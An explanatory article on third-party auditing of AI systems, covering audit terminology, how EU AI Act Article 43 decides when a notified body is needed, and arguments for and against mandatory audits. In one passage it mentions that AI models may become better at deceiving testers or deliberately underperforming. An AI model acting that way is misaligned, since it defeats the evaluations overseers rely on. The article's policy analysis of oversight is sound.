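# Third-party auditing of high-risk AI systems: when it is required and how auditors are selected

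## What is a third-party audit of an AI system?

A third-party audit of an AI system is a systematic examination of the system, or of the company behind it, against criteria fixed in advance. The auditor is a body that did not build the system and does not sell or use it. The company or public body being audited is called the auditee. Finance, health care and aviation have relied on outside audits for decades, but AI auditing is newer, and people use its terms loosely.

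### First, second and third parties

The terms "first-party", "second-party" and "third-party" come from product standards. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checking products, services and organisations against requirements, classifies assessments by the assessor's relationship to what is being assessed. For example, if a vendor tests its own software for ranking job applicants, that is a first-party assessment. If an employer tests the software before buying it, that is a second-party assessment, because the employer has a user's interest in it. A test by a laboratory with no tie to the vendor and no plan to use the software is a third-party assessment.

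A consultant who runs an internal audit on the vendor's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, even though the consultant comes from outside. The standard lists regulators who protect consumers among its examples of second parties, because they represent users. Writers on AI policy mostly ignore this classification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), for instance, treats tests by British and American government institutes as third-party assessment.

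ISO/IEC's vocabulary also distinguishes independence (freedom from another organisation's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the result). A laboratory can be independent of a vendor and still want to please it in the hope of winning another contract.

### Audits, evaluations, certificates and inspections

ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process of gathering relevant information about something and judging objectively how far it meets specified requirements. The requirements must be set first so that the auditor knows what information to collect. The definition does not require an outside auditor, and many companies audit themselves. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, point out that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because companies conduct them in such different ways and rarely share the results.

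A model evaluation is narrower than an audit. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI model, a system or the organisation running it. A benchmark score, such as 83% on a set of hard virology questions, is an evaluation, but it doesn't show on its own whether the model passes or fails. If the developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80%, an auditor would want to know whether the 83% is right, whether the test was sensible, and whether the safeguards exist. Brundage and colleagues call confirming a specific claim "verification". The frontier audits they propose combine verification with evaluation against standards, using information that the company does not publish.

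Certification may follow an audit. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, "certification" means a third party's formal statement that something meets the requirements. When a company makes that statement about its own product, it is called a "declaration". An audit can find problems and result in no certificate. A certificate covers only a stated scope, its issuer can suspend or withdraw it, and it is not by itself a legal guarantee.

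In EU product law, conformity assessment is the whole procedure of showing that a product meets legal requirements. The provider sometimes does this itself and sometimes needs a notified body, which is an outside assessor that an EU member state has designated for the job.

Government inspection differs from all of these because officials can compel a company to cooperate. The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, entered into force in August 2024, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended it in July 2026. Under the amended law, officials from the AI Office (the European Commission's enforcement arm for the Act) can carry out inspections for the AI systems the office supervises. They can enter a company's premises in the Union, examine and copy its records, question its staff, and seal rooms for as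 long as the inspection needs. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help the officials, with the police where appropriate.

An auditor has nothing comparable and sees only what a contract or statute entitles it to see. According to Brundage and colleagues, access at the leading AI developers typically depends on a bespoke contract whose terms are rarely public. The two activities can overlap in one case, because the amended Act also lets the AI Office appoint independent outside auditors to help it with monitoring.

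The word "audit" in a report's title is weak evidence of what was done. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for AI audits that examine how the parts of a system work together, and kept 58. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed or conceptualised an approach rather than applying an existing one. Davis and colleagues also note that work called AI auditing often lacks the independent oversight that is standard in older industries.

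### Systems, models and companies

An auditor can examine an AI system, an AI model or a company's management and practices.

An AI system is a model together with its data feeds, its interface and the setting where people act on its output. One well-known system is COMPAS, a tool used in the US justice system to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica examined the tool's results and reported racial bias against defendants of colour. Verma and colleagues give this examination as an example of an AI audit.

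A model is the trained component of an AI system, and the same model may be used in thousands of products. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. A model audit would build on tests like these by adding criteria and a judgement on whether the model meets them.

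A company audit looks at people and procedures. An auditor might read internal records and interview staff to find out whether a developer followed its own safety policy before its last release, or how well it guards its models against theft. Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to cover the whole organisation because testing the model would not answer such questions, and because a model can do harm inside the company that built it even if it is never released to customers.

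A good result at one level is weak evidence about the others. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Davis and colleagues report that the main causes included a control software update that went into service without adequate review and a lack of pilot training for the errors it could produce. Checking each part alone could have missed both. AI assessment still focuses heavily on parts. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 count by Rismani and colleagues in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

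### What "high-risk" means

The AI Act places its strictest duties, short of outright bans, on "high-risk" AI systems. A system can qualify for this legal category in either of the two ways set out in the European Commission's *Article 6*.

One way an AI system can be high-risk is under product safety law. The system must be a safety component of a product that certain EU laws cover, or be such a product itself, and those laws must also require an outside assessment of the product before it goes on sale. *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, mentions the EU laws on toys, medical devices and radio equipment. It also mentions machinery, but the July 2026 amendments moved most of the AI rules for machinery into that sector's own regulation.

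The same amendments tightened the meaning of "safety component". A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient counts only if its failure would put someone in danger.

The other route is a list of uses in eight areas, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces in full. Three of them come up constantly in debates about auditing:

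- **Hiring.** The list covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, and also software that informs promotion and dismissal.
- **Credit.** Scoring a person's creditworthiness is on the list, within a wider area of essential services. Detecting financial fraud is not.
- **Biometrics.** Identifying people remotely, sorting them by sensitive characteristics and recognising their emotions are all on the list. A system that only confirms that a person is who they claim to be, like the face check that unlocks a phone, is not.

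The remaining areas are critical infrastructure, education, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice together with elections.

A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement itself, and must document it and register the system. The exception does not cover systems that profile people or systems that have a real influence on an outcome. In one of its worked examples, the European Commission concludes that the exception does not apply to a system that influences which candidates employers see and which vacancies jobseekers see.

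The Act requires an outside assessor for only some high-risk systems. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can currently need a notified body. Providers of other listed systems, such as those used for hiring or credit, assess their own products.

A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model at or near the current limit of capability. Brundage and colleagues count a model or system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. An unchanged model can therefore drop out of the category as better ones are released.

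High-risk status depends on a system's purpose, while frontier status depends on a model's capabilities. A small model that scores loan applicants is high-risk even though it is far from the frontier. A frontier model that answers general questions is not high-risk merely because it is powerful, although the Act has separate duties for general-purpose models. A recruitment tool built on that model is a high-risk system, and auditing the tool would be a separate job from auditing the model.

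### Four decisions that people run together

Arguments about AI auditing often go wrong because one person is talking about whether audits should be compulsory and another about who ought to pay for them. There are four separate questions here:

1. Must there be an outside audit at all?
2. Who is qualified to carry it out?
3. Who chooses the auditor for this particular job?
4. Who pays?

A law, a contract or a voluntary promise can determine whether an AI system is audited. Auditors qualify by being competent, and one common way to establish competence is accreditation, a formal recognition that an auditor can do a stated kind of work properly. Accreditation makes an auditor eligible for selection but does not assign it to a particular audit.

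The amended AI Act has one procedure that separates who requires an assessment, who approves the assessors, who chooses one and who pays. It applies where the AI Office supervises a high-risk system that needs an outside assessment, for instance when one company has built both a general-purpose model and a biometric product on top of it. The Act requires the assessment. Member states decide which assessors are qualified and designate them as notified bodies. The Commission chooses a notified body to act on its behalf, and can withdraw the task immediately if the body performs it badly. The provider pays the notified body directly but does not choose it.

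In a voluntary audit, by contrast, the frontier developer decides whether to be audited, judges for itself who is competent, picks the auditor and often pays. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can substantially influence the timing and scope of such assessments and what is published about them. An accreditation programme for frontier auditors was still only a recommendation in their January 2026 paper. An arrangement in which the audited company pays the auditor, and usually also chooses it, is called the auditee-pays model.

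### Who picks the auditor

There are three basic ways to select an auditor. The first is to let the company being audited choose anyone willing to do the work. This is quick and lets the company find a specialist, but it also lets the company shop around for a lenient auditor.

The auditee can instead choose from an approved list, as is generally the case under the ordinary EU procedure for biometric systems. When an outside assessment is necessary, Article 43 of the Act lets the provider choose any of the notified bodies. The list excludes unqualified auditors, but a company can still look for the most lenient one on it.

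A regulator can also appoint the auditor, as in the AI Office procedure. In principle, an insurer or a court could do so, or the auditor could be drawn by lottery. The auditee then loses its influence over the choice, and how good the choice is depends largely on how much the appointing body knows about the system.

Debates about these arrangements often contrast a fixed roster with case-by-case selection. A fixed roster is a standing list of approved auditors from which every audit must draw its staff. Case-by-case selection means choosing an auditor for each audit based on the auditor's fit to the system and freedom from conflicts of interest. "Case by case" refers only to choosing the auditor, not to deciding whether an audit should happen. The auditee or a regulator, for example, could choose the auditor.

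A roster can be combined with case-by-case selection, because it settles who is eligible but not who gets the job. A regulator could keep a roster and assign each new audit to the next name on it, without any case-by-case judgement. It could keep no roster and search for a suitable expert each time. Or it could keep a roster and choose carefully from it. The EU's new coding scheme for notified bodies suits the last approach because it records which types of product or use, and which underlying technologies, each body is competent to assess. For a product that infers emotions from recorded speech, the relevant codes would be those for emotion recognition and for systems that process signals and audio. If three bodies held both codes, but one was ruled out because it had helped design the product last year, someone would still have to choose between the other two.

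## Why require an outside auditor?

The case for compulsory outside audits runs roughly like this:

1. A developer knows things about its AI system that outsiders can't see.
2. The developer gains when people believe the system is safe.
3. If that belief is wrong, other people bear much of the harm.
4. So somebody with no stake in the answer should check, and the developer shouldn't be free to turn the checker away.

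A company that sells software for scoring loan applicants may lose sales if its tests reveal discrimination. The company has the test results, but a rejected applicant sees only the rejection. If nobody checks for discrimination, the applicant goes without the loan and probably never learns why.

Brundage and colleagues make the same argument about frontier developers. Most outside testers get no more access than an ordinary customer. They usually can't tell under what conditions a company ran its own safety tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Developers compete on speed and capability while also deciding for themselves when a model is too risky to release, which puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Even without that pressure, a well-meaning, close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts, so outside review still helps.

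The first two steps show why an outside opinion is worth having, but they don't show that the law should require one, since a company might buy an audit voluntarily to win customers. The third step supports a legal requirement. A company that doesn't bear all the harm from a failure will tend to buy less checking than everyone else would want. Voluntary auditing can also put careful developers at a disadvantage, because they pay for audits while a careless rival makes the same safety claims without one.

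One company's failure can also hurt its more careful competitors. In 2008 a Chinese producer sold baby formula contaminated with melamine, which put thousands of babies in hospital. Brundage and colleagues report that Chinese milk products in general suffered at least a decade of distrust.

A company's own engineers understand its product best, but they can also come under pressure from managers who want it finished. Their knowledge is the usual defence of self-assessment, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) takes this line. The Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, wants outside assessment to complement internal work "where appropriate". Aviation shows the danger of relying on insiders. According to Brundage and colleagues, the US regulator had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX itself. In internal surveys of the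 Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, 39% reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

The outside auditor could be a government agency, but Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, mainly because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. They also don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight.

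### Why publishing more does not close the gap

A cheaper remedy would be to require developers to publish what they know and let anyone check it. This would help a lot for some systems. If the loan-scoring company had to publish its error rates for different ethnic groups, journalists and regulators could make good use of them.

Public disclosure works less well when important details are trade secrets or are dangerous to publish. A full account of how a model blocks requests for help with biological weapons would also show people how to get around the block. Developers already withhold details of their chemical and biological threat models for this reason.

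Interpreting published results also takes expertise. Suppose a developer announces that its model scored below the danger line on a test about pathogens. The Frontier Model Forum points out that such a test might measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Most readers cannot tell which from the score.

An auditor can read the confidential material, judge whether the test was sound, and publish a conclusion without revealing the details. It can also say whether the company's redactions were justified. At present, outsiders often can't find out who did the checking. Brundage and colleagues found that some system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's behaviour and risks, mention outside evaluators without naming them.

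Information that only the company has will probably matter more over time. A company may keep its most dangerous model for internal use, where the public cannot test it. Models may also become better at deceiving testers or deliberately underperforming.

Publication is still useful because an auditor needs claims to check. If a company says only that it thought about safety before release, readers learn little when an auditor confirms it.

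### What finance and product testing suggest

Financial auditing is the closest precedent for having an outsider examine confidential information and publish a judgment. Investors can't inspect a company's books, so an accountant does it for them. Brundage and colleagues compare a system card to a financial statement, and a developer's safety and security measures to the internal controls that a financial auditor examines. Financial audits show that companies can let outsiders examine very sensitive records and stay in business.

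Outside financial auditors have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. Enron and Wirecard both collapsed in scandal despite having auditors, who depended heavily on large clients. AI auditors also have no standards as settled as the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors apply.

Independent laboratories also test everyday products. Miles Brundage, quoted in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026), gives the example of vacuum cleaners, whose batteries have been tested to make sure they won't catch fire. The mark of one testing organisation, Underwriters Laboratories, appears on 22 billion products a year. Companies often seek such marks voluntarily because retailers and insurers want them, but Brundage and colleagues conclude that regulation has often been necessary to get every company to take part.

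AI auditing is somewhat less reliable than laboratory product testing. A laboratory can test a battery for a known failure, such as catching fire, and repeat the test many times, but a general-purpose model can fail in too many ways to fit on a short list.

In older industries, outside review often became mandatory after a disaster. The United States began requiring approval of new medicines after a sulfanilamide product killed more than 100 people in 1937. In aviation, by contrast, industry leaders backed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought commercial flying would never reach its potential unless the government made it safer.

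Brundage and colleagues firmly recommend that governments require audits of the frontier AI they buy, especially for health and defence. They accept that this won't reach developers who sell nothing to governments, but they stop short of recommending a general mandate. They write that direct mandates would guard against weak market pressure but "could overstep", burdening innovators without enough benefit to safety. They leave open a wider requirement for companies or systems above some threshold.

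Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, which would probably get more work if audits became compulsory. The Frontier Model Forum's members have an interest in keeping audits voluntary.

### From a demand in 2023 to pledges in 2026

*Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) lists mandatory third-party auditing and certification as the first of its seven recommendations. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published it that April, after its open letter asking for a halt of at least six months to the riskiest AI experiments. The institute wanted accredited auditors to certify general-purpose models, models trained with large amounts of computing power, and systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing before they were released.

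Under this plan, a developer would have had to show that it had reduced the risks and disclosed those that remained. The institute started from the EU's draft conformity assessments and contrasted them with the voluntary American framework, which let an organisation simply accept the risks it created for everyone else.

In Brundage's view, little had changed for frontier developers by January 2026. He had spent seven years at OpenAI, and he told Kahn that the companies "kind of write their own rules". By September, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) was describing growing support for independent assessment among American policymakers, companies and advocates.

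In December 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The pledges are much weaker than the 2023 proposal, which would have kept systems without a certificate off the market.

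### How rare independent audits are in the research literature

The August 2026 scoping review by Davis and colleagues gives some idea of what happens when outside auditors are not required. The researchers looked for audits that might, for example, check whether a hospital tool corrupts patient records before they reach a diagnostic model. They compared these with aerospace audits, which are expected to use an independent outside auditor, follow a traceable process based on a standard, and test the whole system for system-level faults.

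In November 2024 the researchers searched six academic databases for work on auditing AI and added 77 documents from their own collection. After duplicates and retracted papers were removed, three reviewers screened the rest. They included only documents in English about audits that went beyond the model itself, and excluded technical standards from the big standards bodies. The 58 documents they kept date from 2019 onwards, and about a third concern health care.

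Nearly two-thirds of these were only proposals. Most had no external, independent auditor, although Davis and colleagues give no exact count. They report that nearly 75% used an internal approach. Developers took part in just under half, and fewer than half used the word "auditor". Under 5% cited an established standard or certification.

Davis and colleagues think insiders do the auditing largely because they have access to the data and the model. When outside researchers audited the hiring platform Pymetrics, they examined only one product because they couldn't get access to the other tools.

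The review doesn't measure what share of AI systems in use get an outside audit. It counted documents, mostly academic ones, and a company that pays for a private audit has no particular reason to publish it in a journal. The search also ended two years ago, and fewer than 30% of the documents dealt with general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. Within those limits, independent auditing doesn't seem to arise by itself, which favours a mandate. But the field consists mostly of proposals, which are a weak basis for making audits compulsory.

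### Objections to a badly designed mandate

An audit mandate might protect big companies from competition, because a large developer can absorb the cost more easily than a start-up can. The Frontier Model Forum says that rerunning a developer's tests in full takes substantial time and computing power, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some costs will remain however efficient audits become.

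The main reply is that a law can cover only some companies. Brundage and colleagues propose audits for companies that build frontier models or significantly extend them, not for the many firms that only use them. Those firms might even save money, since one good audit of a model would spare each of them from investigating it alone.

This doesn't help a small company whose own product is dangerous. If police wrongly arrest someone because of face recognition software, the arrest is just as bad whether five people or a large company built the software. A lighter audit or a subsidy might be justified for such a small company, but a blanket exemption for small firms would be hard to defend.

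Every auditor with access to an AI system could leak its secrets or be hacked. The potential harm is unusually great for frontier models, because a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) has more or less copied the model. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants assessors to receive only the information they need, and only after they prove they can protect it.

Davis and colleagues are not persuaded by the general version of this objection, because plenty of industries have intellectual property and their auditors still get access. Under an international audit programme for medical devices, the participating authorities have full access to the systems under audit. Brundage and colleagues add that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their networks.

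An AI auditor could read documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, and a company could divide the most sensitive material among several auditors. But the less an auditor sees, the less reliable its conclusion is. The most demanding audits that Brundage and colleagues describe aren't yet feasible, partly because nobody has fully worked out how to give auditors enough access while protecting confidential information.

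A narrow audit can leave people more confident than they should be. In finance, this is called the expectations gap. The public thinks an audit rules out fraud, but the auditor has promised only reasonable assurance. The gap is worse for AI because the product keeps changing, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A system may also behave worse than anything the testers found.

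Audit reports can address some of this by stating what the auditor examined, how much confidence the evidence supports, and which changes to the system would mean the conclusion no longer applies. Busy customers may still read only the word "passed". The law can at least avoid rewarding shallow audits too generously. Brundage and colleagues think nearly everyone would be worse off if weak audits by unqualified auditors earned developers broad protection from lawsuits.

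These objections are reasons to be careful about who must have an audit, what the auditor sees and what the result entitles a company to, but none of them shows that requiring outside audits is a mistake in principle.

### Objections to any mandate

Perhaps nobody yet knows how to audit high-risk AI systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which isn't hostile to outside assessment, calls reliable AI evaluations notoriously difficult to construct and sees little agreement on the key risks. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can rigorously assess frontier models and that, without technical standards, their results are hard to compare.

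Bramwell (2026) complains in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois has required an audit from a profession that doesn't exist. People with the right skills are scarce, and Kahn reports that the companies that would face the audits often hire them away with lucrative offers. The order of the December pledges is also awkward because, according to Stan, the six companies are due to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum internal standards for their safety controls.

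One reply is that demand for audits will create a supply of auditors. Product-testing laboratories multiplied partly because regulation required tests, and Brundage suggests assembling teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, AI safety non-profits and universities. This is plausible over several years, but less reassuring if the law requires hundreds of audits next spring. Brundage and colleagues also warn that impossible requirements encourage auditors to cut corners.

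The immaturity of AI evaluation methods is a strong argument against requiring auditors to judge now whether a model is safe overall, since nobody can do that reliably today. It is a much weaker argument against requiring them to check whether a developer ran the tests it said it ran, reported the bad results, and followed its own release policy. An auditor can answer much of this from records and interviews.

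Weak methods are also a problem for the developer's own tests. Companies already rely on those tests when they decide to release models, so they would still depend on weak methods without an outside auditor.

**Transparency and liability.** The last objection is that the state should make developers disclose what they can and pay for the harm they cause, but let them decide how to avoid causing it. This objection would stand even if auditors were cheap, discreet and excellent. On this view, developers will buy audits if they are worth the money, or their insurers will insist on them. Even Brundage, a leading advocate of auditing, told Kahn that insurers, investors and large customers could all push developers towards audits.

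Liability works best when a victim knows who caused the harm and can prove it. The rejected loan applicant usually can't, because the company holds the evidence. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute raised a related problem, that the fault for damage done by an AI system might lie with the developer, the company that deployed it or the user. It recommended both audits and strict liability, under which certain developers would pay for harm without anyone having to prove carelessness. An audit can supply evidence that helps a victim or clears a company that behaved responsibly.

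This approach works even less well for very large harms, because a lawsuit comes after the event and a company can't pay out more than it has. Insurance might fill the gap, but some insurers have moved to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

Transparency combined with liability is a serious alternative to mandatory audits where harms are modest, visible and easy to trace. It is much less convincing for hidden discrimination or a catastrophe. Market pressure won't reach every developer either. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., a frontier company that doesn't prioritise selling products to businesses, or even releasing them, and so has few customers who could ask for an audit.

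## When does EU law require an outside assessor?

Software that looks for tumours in medical scans may need a notified body's approval before it goes on sale in the EU, but software that screens job applicants does not, although it is also a high-risk system.

Article 43 of the AI Act sets out when a high-risk system needs an outside assessor, and the July 2026 amendments rewrote part of it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked, contains the full article. Article 43 formally took effect in August 2026, but nobody has to go through the procedure yet because the definition of high-risk systems and the requirements for them won't apply until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products.

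### Article 43 step by step

The provider of a high-risk system can work through the rules in this order:

1. Does one of the laws in Section B of Annex I cover the product? These deal with cars, trains, ships' equipment, aviation and, since July, machinery. If so, Article 43 drops out and the sector's own rules decide who assesses what.
2. Does one of the laws in Section A of Annex I cover it? These deal with toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices and several other kinds of product. If so, the provider follows the assessment procedure in that law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of it.
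3. Is it one of the biometric systems in Annex III? If so, the provider needs a notified body unless it has fully applied the official technical standards.
4. Is it on the Annex III list for any other use? If so, the provider assesses the system itself.

The order matters because a system can be both a regulated product and a listed use. For example, a toy that infers a child's emotions from her voice is also an emotion recognition system. Under the amended text, its maker follows the toy procedure rather than the biometric one.

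### AI inside regulated products

Software that looks for tumours is a medical device in its own right. If it belongs to a class for which EU medical device law requires a notified body, it is high-risk under Article 6 of the AI Act. The notified body then checks it against the AI Act's requirements as part of the medical device assessment, so the maker doesn't need a separate AI assessment. The European Commission had wanted to avoid duplicate checks since 2020, according to *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by four specialists at Germany's accreditation body.

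The same software wouldn't be high-risk by this route if it belonged to a class that manufacturers may assess for themselves. Jacobs and colleagues knew of no complete list of the products that become high-risk this way.

They also think it is a mistake to link the classification to product law, because the result neglects risks specific to AI. A law written to prevent crushed fingers and electric shocks won't necessarily require an outside assessment for a product whose software is unpredictable. They wrote before the July amendments, which kept the link but narrowed it. If a product needs an outside assessment only because it might cause radio interference, for example, that no longer makes the AI inside it high-risk.

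The European Union's amending regulation made the product route stricter in one respect. The original Act gave the notified body access to data and, if necessary, to the model. The amending regulation adds an assessment of the provider's quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its AI) and periodic audits afterwards. It also allows some of the AI Act's requirements to be dropped where a product law already protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2027.

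Some manufacturers of high-risk products can avoid using a notified body by applying harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessment if it has applied all the relevant harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards covering every AI Act requirement for high-risk systems.

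Article 6 makes a product's AI high-risk only if the product must undergo an outside assessment. This is confusing because some manufacturers can choose a procedure without one. The European Union explains that the condition determines how the AI is classified but doesn't affect the manufacturer's choice of assessment procedure. Some AI will therefore be classified as high-risk under this condition even though no outside assessment takes place.

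For cars, trains and the other products in Section B, Jacobs and colleagues found that no assessment procedure currently applies to the AI Act's requirements. Future rules for each sector are supposed to take those requirements into account. Machinery has a firmer timetable, since the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery regulation that apply by 2 August 2028.

### Biometric systems and the role of standards

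Suppose a company sells football clubs a camera system that picks banned fans out of the crowd, and other laws permit its use. This is remote biometric identification, so the company might need a notified body, depending on the harmonised standards.

If the company has applied the harmonised standards for the Act's requirements in full, it may choose between a notified body and assessing itself. It must use a notified body if it has applied only part of the standards, or if there are no standards and the Commission hasn't issued "common specifications" in their place. The Commission can write these specifications itself if the standards bodies refuse the work, miss their deadline or deliver something inadequate. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the outside assessment covers the restricted part.

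If no usable standards or common specifications exist by December 2027, every provider of a listed biometric system will need an outside assessor before putting a new system on the market. Once a full set exists, a provider that follows it won't need an assessor. Outside assessment may therefore be only a temporary requirement for biometrics, which is commonly described as the one listed use for which the Act demands it.

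There is a sensible reason to let a provider skip the outside assessor if it has fully applied the relevant standards. A good standard tells the provider what to measure and how, which leaves less room for wishful thinking. Without one, somebody has to decide how many false matches are too many, or how large a gap in accuracy between ethnic groups is tolerable, and the company selling the cameras is a poor choice to decide that. But the company also decides whether it has applied the standards in full, and no outsider has to confirm this before the cameras are installed.

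If the customer is a police force, an immigration or asylum authority, or an EU institution, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. This is a public body that enforces the rules on products already on sale. Under the law's wording, the provider still seems able to assess itself if it has applied the standards in full.

### CV screening, credit scoring and the other listed uses

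A CV-screening tool that scores applicants generally profiles them, so its provider can't rely on the exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk. The provider must carry out its own assessment of the tool, through the procedure called internal control.

A system that scores people's creditworthiness also doesn't require an outside assessor. If a bank buys the system, the vendor is normally the provider and does the assessment. If the bank builds its own system and puts it into use under its own name, the bank does the assessment.

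A company that sells face recognition to football clubs needs an outside assessor if there are no standards for it to follow. A company that sells a CV screener assesses itself whether or not standards exist, and whether or not it has applied them. If a lack of standards is a good reason to require an outside assessor for biometrics, it's hard to see why it isn't one for hiring.

Either provider could still hire an outside auditor, perhaps to reassure customers, but Article 43 gives the result no legal effect. The Act lets national governments adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and these might include compulsory audits of hiring tools.

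### Internal control compared with a notified body

The Act sets out internal control in Annex VI, which is only four short points long, and the notified body's assessment in Annex VII.

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | The provider checks its own | The notified body assesses it, then audits it periodically |
| Technical documentation | The provider checks that it shows compliance and matches how the system was developed | The notified body examines it and can demand more evidence |
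| Testing | The provider relies on its own tests | The notified body can order more tests, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory |
| Result | A declaration by the provider | A certificate or a reasoned refusal; the provider also signs a declaration |
| Later changes | The provider decides whether they call for a new assessment | The notified body decides |

Annex VI does not require the people who check the system to be different from the people who built it. A careful company might give the job to a separate team with the authority to delay a launch, but a company that has its lead engineer review her own documentation would also be following the procedure.

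Under Annex VII, the notified body first examines the provider's documentation. Where relevant, it also gets full access to the data that the provider used to train and test the system, if necessary through a remote connection. It can examine the trained model itself, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted every other reasonable way of checking the system and made a reasoned request. If the training data are inadequate, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The notified body also has access to the premises where the provider designs and tests its systems.

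The provider must declare in writing that it hasn't submitted the same application to another notified body. This stops providers from applying to several bodies at once and using the most favorable decision.

The provider remains responsible even after a notified body issues a certificate. Under either procedure, the provider signs the declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility and keeps it available to the authorities for ten years.

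### When the provider needs a new assessment

A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change, made after the system goes on sale or into use, that the original assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The rule applies whether the provider intends to sell the modified system to others or the existing customer keeps using it.

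A provider that retrains its credit scorer to take account of rent payments must assess the system again if the original assessment didn't plan for this change and the new data affect compliance with the Act's rules on data quality. It must also do so if it adapts the scorer to set life insurance premiums, because that is a different purpose.

Some systems continue learning after they are sold. Their providers can describe the expected changes in the original documentation, and those changes then don't count as substantial modifications. This is reasonable, since such systems might otherwise need frequent new assessments, but it rewards providers for describing future changes as broadly as they can. A notified body can object to a vague description, whereas under internal control nobody is there to object until an authority investigates.

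Certificates from notified bodies last up to five years for AI under the product laws and up to four years for the uses in Annex III. The notified body can renew them after a reassessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't fix it in time, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate.

Internal control produces no certificate, so there is no expiry date. The provider of a CV screener must manage risks continuously and keep its declaration up to date, but it does not have to repeat the assessment unless it substantially modifies the tool, even if the labour market and the people applying for jobs have changed a good deal since.

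### Exemptions

A national authority can allow a particular high-risk system to be used before its assessment is finished, but only for exceptional reasons such as public security, the protection of life and health, or the protection of key infrastructure. The permission is temporary and covers only that country, and the authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements. Other member states and the Commission then have 15 days to object.

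In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without permission and request permission during or after use. If permission is refused, they must stop using the system at once and discard the results. Neither exemption applies to AI in products such as medical devices and toys, where only the exemptions in the product law apply.

Systems already on the market have a much larger exemption. The high-risk rules will cover them only if their design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. According to the European Union's explanation of the amendments, the exemption covers the whole type and model. If a company lawfully sells one unit before that date, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without a certificate or assessment.

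A company could therefore rush a face recognition system onto the market in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. The exemption will probably matter less for software that its makers rework every few months. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody has changed them. Components of the EU's large migration and policing databases, such as the Schengen Information System, have until the end of 2030 if they were in use before August 2027.

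### Why the dates moved

The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to apply on 2 August 2026 but will now apply on 2 December 2027. The start date for the rules on AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Union said it postponed the dates mainly because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Keeping the old dates would have forced companies to comply before they had the tools to do so, at a cost that legislators thought unjustified.

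The amendments postponing the deadline entered into force on 27 July, only six days before the original date. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators had expected a deal in late April but were still arguing about the product laws in Annex I.

Postponement was a reasonable response to missing standards, but it means that for sixteen months hiring and credit systems can go on sale without even a documented self-assessment. Many of them can then claim the exemption for existing systems.

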